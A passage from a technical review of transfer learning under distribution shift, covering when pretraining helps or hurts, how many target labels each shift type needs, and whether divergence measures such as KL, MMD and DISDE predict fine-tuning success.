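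| Shift | What becomes wrong | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift, every class in the fine-tuning sample | The offsets in the head | Strong: it follows from Bayes' rule if each class looks the same. Khorasani and colleagues found little harm, but with three easy classes. |
| Label shift, some classes missing from the sample | Mainly the offsets; the features too if the head stays frozen | Moderate: Mai and colleagues tested many datasets, but mostly with large samples. |
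| Covariate shift, inputs unlike the source | The features, the head or both | Strong that it can do serious harm. Moderate that pretraining reduces the harm, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found. |
| Covariate shift, inputs within the source's range | Nothing, if the model has learned the true rule; otherwise its compromise between different regions | Strong in theory, with few direct tests on fine-tuned networks. |
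| Conditional shift, old features still sufficient | The head | Strong in theory. The clearest experiment, with renumbered classes, is artificial. |
| Conditional shift, new features needed | The features and the head | Limited: the proof covers two-layer networks with one missing feature. |
| Covariate and conditional shift together | The features and the head | Limited: the airfoil study used one kind of network and never changed the rule alone. |

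## How many target examples does each shift require, and when does pretraining stop helping?

Pretraining gives an estimate that needs no target labels but may be wrong for the target. An estimate from target data is right on average but noisy when the sample is small. Suppose a clinic wants to know the average of some measurement among its patients. The average from a very large source dataset is off by b, with no random error. The average over n of the clinic's own patients is unbiased, with variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement among those patients. The target estimate therefore has the lower expected squared error once n exceeds σ²/b². With σ = 1 and b = 0.2, the threshold is 25 patients.

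At 25 patients, each estimate has an expected squared error of 0.04. An equal mix has half the bias and half the random error, so its expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, half the error of either alone. The crossover therefore shows which estimate to choose if the clinic can use only one, but not when to stop combining them.

The best mix gives the source a weight of (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + b²), and its expected squared error is

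σ² / (n + σ²/b²)

The source estimate is therefore as useful as data from 25 extra patients, however many the clinic already has. With n patients, the sample-efficiency gain is (n + 25)/n, which is 2 for 25 patients, 1.25 for 100 and 1.025 for 1,000. The source never stops helping in this example, though its contribution soon becomes negligible.

The best weight depends on b, which the clinic doesn't know. If the clinic kept an equal mix as it added patients, the source would start to do harm once the sample exceeded 75.

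### A cut-off for source data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study the same choice for classifiers. They minimize a weighted mix of the two error rates, α × target error + (1 − α) × source error. The best α depends on the divergence between source and target, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the classifier. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit on the excess target error is

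√(V (α²/N + (1 − α)²/M)) + (1 − α) A

As before, N and M are the numbers of target and source examples, and V is the VC dimension. A is the sum of the two shift terms in the sharper error bound from the previous section. If A is zero, the best α is N/(N + M), which gives every example the same weight.

The limit is lowest at α = 1, meaning that the source data should be ignored, once

N ≥ V/A²

With V = 10 and A = 0.1, the cut-off is 1,000 target examples. With A = 0.2, it is 250.

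This cut-off resembles the crossover at σ²/b², and it works the same way when source data is unlimited. The bound is then α√(V/N) + (1 − α)A, a straight line in α, so its lowest point is always at one end. Below the cut-off, the bound is lowest with only source data, and above it, with only target data. In the clinic's case, however, a mix was best at exactly that point. The results differ because the bound adds bias and random error as if they always had the same sign, while expected squared error adds their squares. The cut-off therefore marks where source data stops improving the guarantee, but source data may still reduce the actual error well beyond it.

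### Frozen features stop helping before fine-tuned ones

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, show when pretraining helps or hurts in linear networks. Their source and target tasks have the same input distribution, but the target rule is at an angle θ to the source rule. They call this label shift, but in the terms used here it is a conditional shift.

As in Shachaf and colleagues' networks, pretraining from very small starting weights leaves a single feature, which a new head can only rescale. If both rules have length 1, linear probing leaves a squared error of about sin²θ, however many target examples it uses. Without noise, a network trained from scratch on n examples with d inputs has an error of 1 − n/d. Probing is therefore better only while

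n/d < cos²θ

With 1,000 inputs, probing beats training from scratch up to 750 examples when the angle is 30 degrees, up to 500 at 45 degrees and up to 250 at 60 degrees.

Full fine-tuning has no such crossover. For any n below d, it helps at angles below 60 degrees and hurts at larger ones, as in the earlier linear example. The table gives the squared errors at 45 degrees with 1,000 inputs.

| Target examples | From scratch | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
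|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 800 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With 800 examples, the same pretrained network gives negative transfer when its features are frozen and positive transfer when they are fine-tuned. With 100 examples, freezing the features works slightly better than fine-tuning them.

Label noise makes it harder to predict when pretraining helps. If the noise variance is 4% of the signal, probing hurts between about 550 and 910 examples and again above 1,080, but helps in between. It helps there because a network trained from scratch fits the noise exactly, and its error rises sharply when the number of examples is close to the number of inputs. Tahir and colleagues call the result anomalous positive transfer, and it occurs even when the two rules are at right angles. Since the effect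 comes from the scratch-trained network getting worse rather than the pretrained feature getting better, regularizing that network would probably remove most of it. Adding a ridge penalty to shrink the new head's weights only increases the error of probing, because it weakens the one useful feature.

Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-layer nonlinear networks when the source task lacked some of the features that the target needed. Probing left an error equal to the part of the target rule that the source features could not express, while the error from training from scratch fell as n^−1.18. Setting the two errors equal predicted the crossover well for large samples. By this formula, halving the probing error moves the crossover to 1.8 times as many examples.

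### When the source estimate is noisy too

In *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) drop the assumption that pretraining learns the source rule perfectly. Their method first finds a rule that fits the source data exactly, then picks the closest rule to it that fits the target data exactly. Both datasets have fewer examples than the number of input variables, d.

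Let R be the squared difference between the two rules divided by the squared length of the target rule, and let S be the squared length of the target rule divided by the variance of the source noise. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, pretraining on M source examples lowers the expected error exactly when R < 1 and

S(1 − R) > d/(d − M − 1)

For rules of equal length, R < 1 is the same 60-degree limit as before. The second condition means that pretraining can also hurt at smaller angles if the source labels are too noisy.

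The number of target examples N does not appear in either condition. More target data shrinks the benefit by a factor of 1 − N/d but cannot turn it into harm, whereas more source data can. With 1,000 inputs, S = 10 and R = 0.4, the best source sample has about 591 examples, and adding more makes the result worse. This again comes from exactly fitting noisy data when the sample size approaches the number of inputs, so it is weak evidence about pretraining sets with millions of images.

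Pooling the source and target data was riskier in their simulations. With 25 target examples and three sources of 75 examples each, pooling did very badly under every shift they tried, though it could do well when there was no shift. Fine-tuning still beat a target-only fit with R = 0.6 when only the rule had changed. Pooling has to fit a single rule to both datasets, while fine-tuning can depart from the source rule wherever target examples contradict it.

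When the inputs had also changed, one of the three sources did cause negative transfer. Kim and colleagues screen for such sources with cross-validation. They repeatedly hold out a fifth of the target data, compare each source's fine-tuned model with a target-only model on the held-out part, and drop sources whose models do clearly worse. In the simulations, this removed the harmful source.

### Adding new features to the old ones

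Another way to limit the harm is to train new features alongside the pretrained ones. *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu, Nakada and colleagues, 2025) proposes ReFine, a method that keeps the pretrained features frozen, trains a small new network on the target inputs, and feeds both sets of features to a new head. The new network only has to learn what the pretrained features leave out if they are good, and it can learn the whole task by itself if they are useless.

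For a target rule with smoothness β, d inputs and p pretrained features, Xu and colleagues prove that the excess squared error shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the best possible rate for training from scratch. If d is five times β, halving that term takes about 11 times as many examples, while halving p/n takes only twice as many. When the old features express almost the whole target rule, the first term nearly vanishes and the faster rate takes over.

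The guarantee covers only the rate, so ReFine may still do worse than a from-scratch network on a particular sample. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the first three rows, Xu and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 for pretraining, but altered it first.

| Source data | From scratch | Linear probing | ReFine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of labels flipped at random | 56.1 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| 80% of labels flipped at random | 56.6 | 19.5 | 56.6 |
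| Very uneven class sizes | 56.4 | 53.2 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.6 | 38.9 | 54.4 |

ReFine avoided the collapse when 80% of labels were flipped, but with CIFAR-100 as the source it scored 2 points lower than no transfer. The paper at one point describes its no-transfer baseline as reusing pretrained features, but that baseline scored about 56% however badly the source data was damaged, which is consistent with a network trained from scratch.

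The first three rows share a target task, so they also allow a rough comparison of shifts. Flipping labels changes P(Y|X) in the source, and uneven class sizes change P(Y). Probing scored 37 points below training from scratch after the heavier flipping, 3 points below with uneven classes, and 9 points above after the lighter flipping. A moderate change in P(Y|X) therefore did less harm than a severe change in P(Y). However, random flips are an unusual conditional shift because they add noise rather than replacing one rule with another.

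Some pretrained features lack information the target task needs. Xu and colleagues used scGPT, a model pretrained on the gene activity of separated cells, to identify anatomical regions of a lymph node, which depend on where each cell sits. With 1,000 labelled cells, methods that relied on scGPT's features had F1 scores of 0.24 to 0.29, and more labels helped them little. A network trained from scratch with the cells' positions scored 0.47, and ReFine, which added positions to scGPT's features, scored 0.52.

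### Counting what has to be relearned

The number of target labels a shift requires depends on how many directions it changes the data-generating process in. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, prove this for linear models in which the outcome causes the inputs. No method that uses only target data can guarantee an error below the order of d/n, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of target labels. If the shift changes only r directions, also using source data can reduce this error to about r/n.

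Their simplest example has three inputs whose averages differ between source and target. Fine-tuning goes as follows:

1. Fit the source data with a rule that gives the same average prediction in both datasets. Its weights are (47, 59, 71)/272, while the best target weights are (68, 68, 68)/272.
2. Use unlabelled target inputs to compute the direction in which the rule still needs to change. This is the difference between the average inputs, adjusted for how the target inputs vary together, and it comes out proportional to (7, 3, −1).
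3. Use target labels to estimate how far to move in that direction. The answer is 3/272, because 3 × (7, 3, −1) = (21, 9, −3), exactly the gap between the two sets of weights.

The model has to learn one number from the labels instead of three. With 1,000 inputs and a change in five directions, it would have to learn five numbers instead of 1,000.

Ha and Chen apply the idea to three kinds of change:

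- A disturbance, such as new lighting or a different scanner, moves many inputs together and is also related to the outcome. Unlabelled inputs reveal the directions, but only in large numbers. With 1,000 inputs, five directions and 100 target labels, the method needs on the order of 20,000 labelled source examples and as many unlabelled inputs from each dataset.
- The links among the inputs change for r of them. Unlabelled data isn't necessary here, but the method has to find out which r weights changed, which multiplies the number of labels by about log d.
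- The outcome affects the inputs differently. The method then needs several source datasets that already differ from one another in the same directions.

If a disturbance affects only the inputs and is unrelated to the outcome, adaptation needs no target labels. The best prediction rule still changes, because noisier inputs should get less weight. But the source data shows how each input varies with the outcome, and unlabelled target data shows how the inputs vary with one another. Together, these relationships determine the new rule.

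When the type of shift is unknown, Ha and Chen fine-tune from several starting points and use a small set of target labels to choose among the resulting models. The number of extra labels needed for this choice grows only logarithmically with the number of starting points.

The same counting gives a rough comparison of covariate, label and conditional shift. The example is a two-class head on 512 features, which has 513 numbers that affect its predictions. We assume that estimating r numbers from n labels gives an error of r/n. The last column shows how many labels bring the error down to 0.05.

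| Shift | Numbers to learn | Target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, source rule already right on the target inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Label shift | 1 | 20 |
| Covariate shift, source data uninformative in ten known directions | 10 | 200 |
| Conditional shift in ten known directions | 10 | 200 |
| Conditional shift to an unrelated rule on the same features | 513 | 10,260 |

These figures are extrapolations from Ha and Chen's linear models with all constants set to 1, so only their ratios mean much. They also assume that the features are adequate. Label shift requires few target examples because its correction does not grow with the number of features. Covariate and conditional shift require the same number of target examples when they leave the same number of directions to learn. More source data can also repair covariate shift, but not conditional shift. In the linear theory, it takes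 about N² source examples to replace N target examples.

A change that is cheap to ignore can still be expensive to correct. Estimating r numbers from n labels adds an error of about rσ²/n, while leaving the source rule alone costs b². Correcting the rule is therefore worthwhile, if those are the only two choices, once

n > rσ²/b²

This is the clinic's crossover multiplied by r. With σ = 1 and b = 0.2, the crossover is 25 labels if the whole error lies in one known direction, but 12,825 if the error is spread over 513 directions. This is a reason to train few weights on a small sample, provided they are the weights the shift made wrong.

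### Learning curves from real tasks

In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks to predict age or sex from about 795,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They then fine-tuned the networks to predict heart attacks within 30 days among emergency patients with chest pain. They included a proper control trained from scratch and varied the size of both the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets.

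With all 24,916 target ECGs, pretraining on age raised the best network's area under the ROC curve from 0.793 to 0.852. A pretrained network with a tenth of the target data matched one trained from scratch on all of it. That tenth still included about 2,500 ECGs and about 140 heart attacks, so the study doesn't show what happens with a few dozen patients.

Pretraining helped less as target data grew. With 80,000 ECGs, it added 9 percentage points for small target samples and 3 for large ones. Ten times as much source data added roughly 3 more points at any target size. The networks had learned more than how to infer age and sex, which also predict heart attacks. Pretraining on age still raised the area under the curve from 0.814 to 0.850 after the researchers gave both facts to a final model.

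The source of the pretraining data mattered little. Pretraining on about 17,000 ECGs from a separate database, most of them recorded in the 1990s, worked about as well as pretraining on a similar number from the same Swedish region as the target patients.

Fahim and Karim (2026) tested much smaller samples in *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development*. Their survey data cover 357,709 children in 44 countries, with 11 inputs such as the mother's education and the number of children's books at home. They first trained a network to fill in hidden inputs, then fine-tuned it to predict whether children in a new region were developmentally on track. They compared it with gradient-boosted decision trees trained only on the local sample. The values in the last column are interpolated between the paper's results.

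| Labelled children | Area under the curve, gradient boosting | Area under the curve, pretrained | Children gradient boosting needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.652 | about 130 |
| 100 | 0.635 | 0.683 | about 240 |
| 200 | 0.675 | 0.705 | about 370 |
| 500 | 0.719 | 0.734 | – |

By this estimate, pretraining made each label worth 2.7 times as much with 50 children and 1.9 times as much with 200. When both methods had the full global dataset, gradient boosting did better, scoring 0.814 against 0.799 for a pretrained encoder. But comparing these methods mixes the effect of pretraining with the difference between a neural network and decision trees. The paper reports no small-sample results for the same network trained from scratch, so 2.7 and 1.9 don't strictly measure how much pretraining improved sample efficiency.

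Training a new model on a few local labels could also work less well than using the pretrained model with none. In Tuvalu, gradient boosting trained on data from 50 local children scored 0.58, while the pretrained model scored 0.68.

In an older example, pretraining appears to fail at a specific sample size. Huang and Tian (2024), in *Reservoir parameters prediction based on spatially transferred long short-term memory network*, predicted the porosity of rock at different depths of a gas or oil well. They pretrained a network on 3,791 measurements from one well and fine-tuned it on a few from another. With 17 target measurements, the fine-tuned network had a mean squared error of 0.27, compared with 0.77 for a network trained only on the target data and 13.7 for the pretrained network without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still had a large advantage with 35 measurements, but with 70 the fine-tuned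 network did worse than a competitor.

That competitor had trained on a mixture of source and target data, so the reversal shows that mixing overtook fine-tuning, not that the source data had stopped helping. The researchers also chose the training depths at random from the same well as the test depths, so many test points probably lay close to a training point. The figure of seventy is best treated as a result for one pair of wells.

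These studies' curves show how quickly the benefit of pretraining fades, but not which type of shift is responsible, because none of the studies isolates one. The ECG networks moved from predicting age to predicting heart attacks, and the chest-pain patients were about ten years younger than the source patients. The survey encoder was pretrained without outcomes, so label shift from pretraining is undefined, and both the inputs and their relation to development may differ between countries. In the two wells, average porosity was 2.3% and 5.0%, and most of the inputs differed too.

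### Can a formula predict the curve?

*Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a 2021 paper by Hernandez and colleagues, made an influential attempt. They pretrained language models on text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and measured how much extra code a from-scratch model would need to match them. When code was scarce, this extra amount grew in proportion to

(fine-tuning data)^0.18 × (number of weights)^0.38

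Pretraining helped as much as training on a certain amount of extra code would have. This amount was about 1.5 times as large with ten times as much fine-tuning data, and 2.4 times as large with a model ten times larger. Because the amount grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning data, pretraining improves sample efficiency less as fine-tuning data increases. With plentiful code, small pretrained models could even do worse than models trained from scratch, which the paper calls ossification.

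The clinic's source estimate was equivalent to a fixed 25 patients, so real pretraining did somewhat better than that simple model. But the exponents come from one pair of datasets. In the airfoil study, the number of extra simulations that pretraining was equivalent to grew faster when both the physics and the shapes changed than when only the shapes did, which is why the ranking of the two tasks by gain reversed.

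Later work on simpler models found a different curve. Radhakrishnan, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning with Kernel Methods*, studied kernel machines, which apply linear regression to transformed inputs. They trained one on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures and then trained another to turn its predictions into labels for a new task. This works even without shared classes: a model that knows balls and poles can help to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1. Accuracy on four target datasets closely followed

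a log n + b

where n is the number of target examples and a and b are constants for each task. A curve fitted to the five smallest samples predicted accuracy on much larger ones to within 2%. It can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The models without transfer also followed logarithmic curves. If both curves have the same slope a, pretraining has the same effect as multiplying the number of target examples by a constant, and the gain stays the same as examples are added. If the from-scratch curve is steeper, the two eventually cross, after which pretraining hurts performance.

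Someone with 200 labels can train the pretrained model and a from-scratch control on 25, 50, 100 and 150 of them, test on the rest, and see whether the gap between their scores narrows as the training set grows. Each size needs several random draws. In Fahim and Karim's study, the pretrained model's score with 50 children had a standard deviation of 0.057, larger than its average lead of 0.044.

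## Can a measured divergence predict whether fine-tuning will work?

No rule such as "do not transfer above this KL value" can hold in general, because the divergence between source and target inputs can be enormous when the classifier trained on the source still works perfectly on the target, and zero when it fails on almost every target case. Such a rule would save a lot of work, since measuring the input divergence doesn't require the target labels or the many training runs needed to compare learning curves.

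### Two counterexamples

Suppose the inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, and the outcome depends only on x₁. Feature x₂ is independent of x₁ and follows a normal distribution with variance 1. In the target, the average of x₂ moves by δ and nothing else changes. The KL divergence between the inputs is then δ²/2, which grows without limit as δ increases. The best classifier uses only x₁, so its accuracy stays the same.

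Flipping every label in a task with two equally common classes changes neither the inputs nor the class proportions, so every divergence measured on either is zero. But a classifier that was right on 90% of source cases is right on only 10% of the flipped target cases.

Fine-tuning makes both examples less extreme. A classifier trained on real data would give x₂ a small weight by chance. With a weight of 0.05, a shift of 10 moves every score by 0.5, which is enough to change some borderline answers, though a new offset would fix this. Reversing the sign of the head completely corrects for the flipped labels. With noise-free labels, the flip gives the joint distributions a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, yet the old features still predict the new labels perfectly. Even a divergence that included the labels would therefore be a poor guide to success after fine-tuning.

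### What the main divergences measure

KL divergence and total variation compare probabilities. Researchers can't write down the probability of a photograph, so they usually compute these measures on something simpler, such as word frequencies or a network's features. KL is infinite if the target contains anything that never occurs in the source. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Knowledge Adaptation* (2017) describes as a smoothed, symmetric variant of KL, avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

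Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares source and target samples directly, using a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs from 0 (far apart) to 1 (identical). The squared MMD is the average similarity between two source inputs, plus the average similarity between two target inputs, minus twice the average similarity between a source input and a target input. The result depends on the kernel's width, which sets how far apart two inputs must be to count as different.

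The classifier-based divergence, also called the proxy A-distance, turns the comparison into a prediction problem:

1. Mix equal numbers of source and target inputs, and mark each with its origin.
2. Train a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the origin.
3. Measure its error rate e on the rest.
4. Compute 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right.

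At the first clinic, 50% of patients test positive, compared with 18% at the second. A classifier that sees only the test result does best by guessing the first clinic after a positive result and the second after a negative one. On an equal mixture of patients from the two clinics, it is wrong 34% of the time. The distance is therefore 0.64, twice the total variation of 0.32. The best possible classifier always gives a distance of twice the total variation, and a weaker one gives a smaller distance.

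Tasche notes that the area under the ROC curve of such a classifier can also measure similarity. A classifier that receives the outcome along with the input can detect flipped labels too, but this requires labelled target data.

The next table applies the measures to the two counterexamples. The MMD row uses the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/4) on x₂ alone.

| | x₂ moves by 0.5 | x₂ moves by 2 | x₂ moves by 10 | All labels flipped |
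|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.13 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Squared MMD | 0.04 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Classifier-based divergence | 0.39 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Target accuracy of a classifier that is 90% accurate on the source | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Some distances do take labels into account. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) describes one based on optimal transport, which measures how far the source examples would have to move to match the target examples. It represents each label by the distribution of features in that class. If two datasets are identical except that all the labels are flipped, this distance is still zero, because each renamed class has the same feature distribution as one of the old classes. That suits someone who plans to train a new head, but would mislead someone who plans to keep the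 old one.

### How much can 50 examples show?

If half of 50 randomly chosen target examples have the outcome, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.07. The 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with no shift and with a fairly large one. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% with 80% probability takes about 200 labels.

With more classes, chance alone produces an apparent shift. If ten classes are equally common in both source and target, the total variation measured from 50 target labels averages 0.17, although the true value is zero.

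Estimates of distance between inputs can have the same upward bias. In high dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart, because few points have close neighbours. Chen and Xia note that the bias of an optimal-transport distance in d dimensions shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size. With ten dimensions, halving the bias requires about 1,000 times as many examples. They reduce it by splitting each dataset in half, measuring the squared distance between the two halves, and subtracting this from the squared distance between source and target.

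Detecting that text inputs have changed at all can be much easier. *How different is different?* (Li and Groth, 2024) used MMD to compare 12 datasets for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and other things in text. In ten pairs of datasets, the five closest and the five most distant, the test detected a shift in six pairs with five sentences and in all ten with 50. But a test that detects nearly every difference doesn't show which differences matter for fine-tuning.

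### Do divergences track performance on real tasks?

In *Domain Divergences* (2020), Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues compared 12 divergence measures in 130 combinations of source and target text. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the source and correlated each measure with the drop in performance on the target. The table gives the correlations for five of the measures.

| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Named-entity recognition | Sentiment |
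|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon, word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Classifier-based | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| MMD, one of four kernels | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best on every task. For tagging and entity recognition, even the best one accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the drop in performance. The sentiment figures are higher, but they come from only five kinds of review. Kashyap and colleagues recommend the classifier-based measure when there are enough examples to train the classifier, and Jensen–Shannon divergence as a simple alternative. In *Knowledge Adaptation*, the classifier-based measure did no better than Jensen–Shannon.

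Li and Groth found that differences in the label categories were more significantly related to performance (P < 0.0001) than sentence-level MMD (P = 0.002) or word frequencies (P = 0.042). This is weaker evidence than it seems that a change in outcomes does more harm than a change in inputs, because their label shift includes categories that are missing altogether. A model trained on news cannot output "Method" or "Metric", the categories in a dataset of scientific abstracts, so it scores zero there whatever the text looks like. P-values also measure how unlikely a relationship is to arise by chance, not how strong it is.

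An input distance can be badly misleading. Two datasets of informal online text, BTC and WNUT17, were the closest of all their pairs by MMD, but a model fine-tuned on BTC had an F1 score of 0.87 on BTC and only 0.24 on WNUT17. A model trained on WNUT17 itself scored 0.70 there. The BTC model scored 0.62 on Wikipedia text, whose categories are more similar to BTC's.

Li and Groth conclude that measuring shift can guide how much data to collect for fine-tuning, but they didn't test this, because they never fine-tuned a source model on target data. Kashyap and colleagues didn't fine-tune one either.

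### Shifts of the class averages

In *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, Alvandi and Rezaei (2025) used a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 by contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. For 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, they measured how far each corruption moved each class's average features, then averaged this distance over the classes. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the distance grew.

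The pattern also held when the original averages were computed from clusters of similar images instead of labelled classes. The paper reports a similar result for photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

This is better evidence than a raw input divergence because it measures movement in the features the classifier uses. But the classifier in these tests kept its original class averages, so the results measure the damage corruption does to an unadapted model, not how much of that damage fine-tuning can repair. More severe corruption also removes information from the images as it moves the averages, so the movement may explain only part of the relationship.

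The theory gives weaker support than the experiment. In Alvandi and Rezaei's derivation, the harm depends on how differently two classes move. If every class moves by the same amount in the same direction, the harm term is zero, but the distance they measured can still be large. Their error bound also subtracts a term that it should add, so the printed bound decreases as the shift grows.

*Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) does include fine-tuning. It studies models that predict how road users will move, and calculates KL divergence between datasets in a learned feature space. Besides testing unadapted models on 552 ordered pairs of datasets, it pretrains models on several candidate sources and fine-tunes each on the Argoverse driving dataset. Sources with a lower KL divergence from Argoverse generally gave better results. This supports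 using a divergence to rank possible sources for one target. It doesn't establish a divergence above which fine-tuning stops helping, since even the most distant source might beat training from scratch.

The KL values reported for generated images compared only class proportions and predicted accuracy poorly. The transfer exponent is more informative in theory because it depends on the classifiers as well as the inputs, but calculating it requires knowing how the classifiers perform on the target.

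### Measuring the inputs and the rule separately

A single number cannot distinguish a change in inputs from a change in the rule that links inputs to outcomes. Chen and Xia therefore measure the two separately, using the matching of nearby source and target inputs described earlier. Their error bound is

target error ≤ source error + a × input shift + b × rule shift

*a* depends on how sharply the model's output can change when the input changes, and *b* depends on how sharply the loss changes with the true label. Unlike the older bounds, this one covers numerical outcomes and noisy labels. It was tighter than the bound by Zhao and colleagues on artificial two-class tasks, especially for large shifts.

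The bound was also tested on three real datasets. In one task, predicting the transition temperatures of mutated enzymes, 60 enzyme families served as the source and 120 others as separate targets. There the bound followed the actual error closely, and most of the difficulty came from the rule shift. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error during training.

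Neither term gives a usable cut-off. In the first counterexample, the input term grows with δ even if the classifier gives x₂ no weight, because *a* reflects the direction in which the model is most sensitive. The rule term is too high when labels are noisy. Suppose one outcome has a 90% probability for every input in both source and target. The method compares one source label with one target label, and these differ 18% of the time by chance, so the measured rule shift is 0.18 even though the rule has not changed.

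Estimating the rule shift also requires labelled target data. With those labels, one can measure the model's target error directly, which is more informative than an upper limit on it. The separate measures are more useful for diagnosing a model's failure than for predicting it.

### Splitting a drop in performance

DISDE, the method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, starts from the measured drop in performance. Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky designed it for cases where there are enough target labels to evaluate a model but not enough to train a new one. The difficulty is that one can compare P(Y|X) in two places only for inputs that occur in both. DISDE therefore builds a shared population, in which each input has a weight proportional to

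p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p and q are the source and target input distributions. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the model's average error on held-out source examples and on labelled target examples.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability π(x) that an input came from the target, correcting for any difference in sample size.
3. Weight each source example by π(x) and each target example by 1 − π(x), so that both samples resemble the shared population.
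4. Calculate the two weighted average errors, and take the differences between successive stages.

For example, suppose 80% of source patients but 20% of target patients are under 60. A model is wrong for 10% of younger patients in both places. For older patients, it is wrong for 20% in the source and 30% in the target. Its overall error is 12% in the source and 26% in the target. In the shared population, which is half young and half old, the error is 15% with source outcomes and 20% with target outcomes. Of the 14-point increase, 9 points come from the change in inputs (3 from 12% to 15%, and 6 from 20% to 26%) and 5 come from the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

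Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict employment from census data. They constructed each shift, so they knew what the method should find. The table gives the method's estimate of each part of the drop, in percentage points.

| Source data and target | Inputs, source to shared | Relation | Inputs, shared to target | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia without education data; Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% to 70% |
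| Only people aged 25 or under; all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under; all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the source data | 69% to 80% |

DISDE identified the right type of shift in all three cases, and a remedy suited to that type raised accuracy. It was less useful for choosing between input remedies. In the last case, most of the performance drop came between the shared population and the target, which would normally suggest collecting new data, yet reweighting was enough. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input parts may not mean much.

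They also used DISDE to find out why DANN, a domain-adaptation method that matches source and target features, failed on satellite images. With ordinary training, accuracy fell 7.4 points on the target, almost all because the distribution of features changed. DANN reduced the drop from that change to 1.7 points, but a change in the relation between features and outcomes now accounted for 5.3 points. The total drop was 7.0 points, so DANN had mostly replaced one kind of shift with another.

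DISDE needs more target labels than many fine-tuning projects have. At 61% accuracy, 50 labels give a standard error of 7 points, which is larger than the 6.3-point relation part in the Maryland example. Reducing the standard error to half the size of that part would take at least 240 labels, and more in practice because weighting reduces the effective sample size. The method also cannot compare photographs with X-rays, because the two share no inputs. Nor does it apply to scores such as F1 that are not averages over examples. Replacing X with Y in the calculation gives a version for label shift.

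Other methods give a more detailed breakdown. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, attribute a change in performance to several separate shifts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* first looks for subgroups in which performance has fallen too far because of shifts in the inputs or outcomes, then for the variables that explain the fall. Looking for small subgroups makes a shortage of labels worse.

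### Testing for each type of shift

Each type of shift calls for a different test. MMD and the classifier-based measure can test for a change in P(X) using only unlabelled inputs. To test for a change in P(Y), one can count the labels in a random target sample and compare their shares with those in the source data.

A test for conditional shift should first correct for the new label proportions, then check whether the corrected probabilities match the target labels. At the second clinic, the corrected probability of disease after a positive result is 50%. If a second infection also triggers the test, the true probability is 30%. To detect this difference four times out of five, the clinic would need about 47 patients with positive results, assuming it knows its prevalence. Since 30% of its patients would test positive, it would have to label about 160 random patients to find 47 with positive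 results.

A mismatch that remains after the correction shows that something besides the label proportions has changed, but the relation between inputs and labels may not have. A model that learned this relation badly from the source data would also give wrong probabilities in a new region of inputs. If the source data contains similar cases, checking the model's predictions on them can help separate the two explanations.

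### What unlabelled data cannot certify

As the flipped labels showed, P(Y|X) can change without any change in the unlabelled inputs. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, work out the consequences for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels for an input, such as "fox or dog". They require the list to contain the right label for at least 90% of the examples in every class, not just on average. The model includes a class if its score passes a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the scores of target examples from that class.

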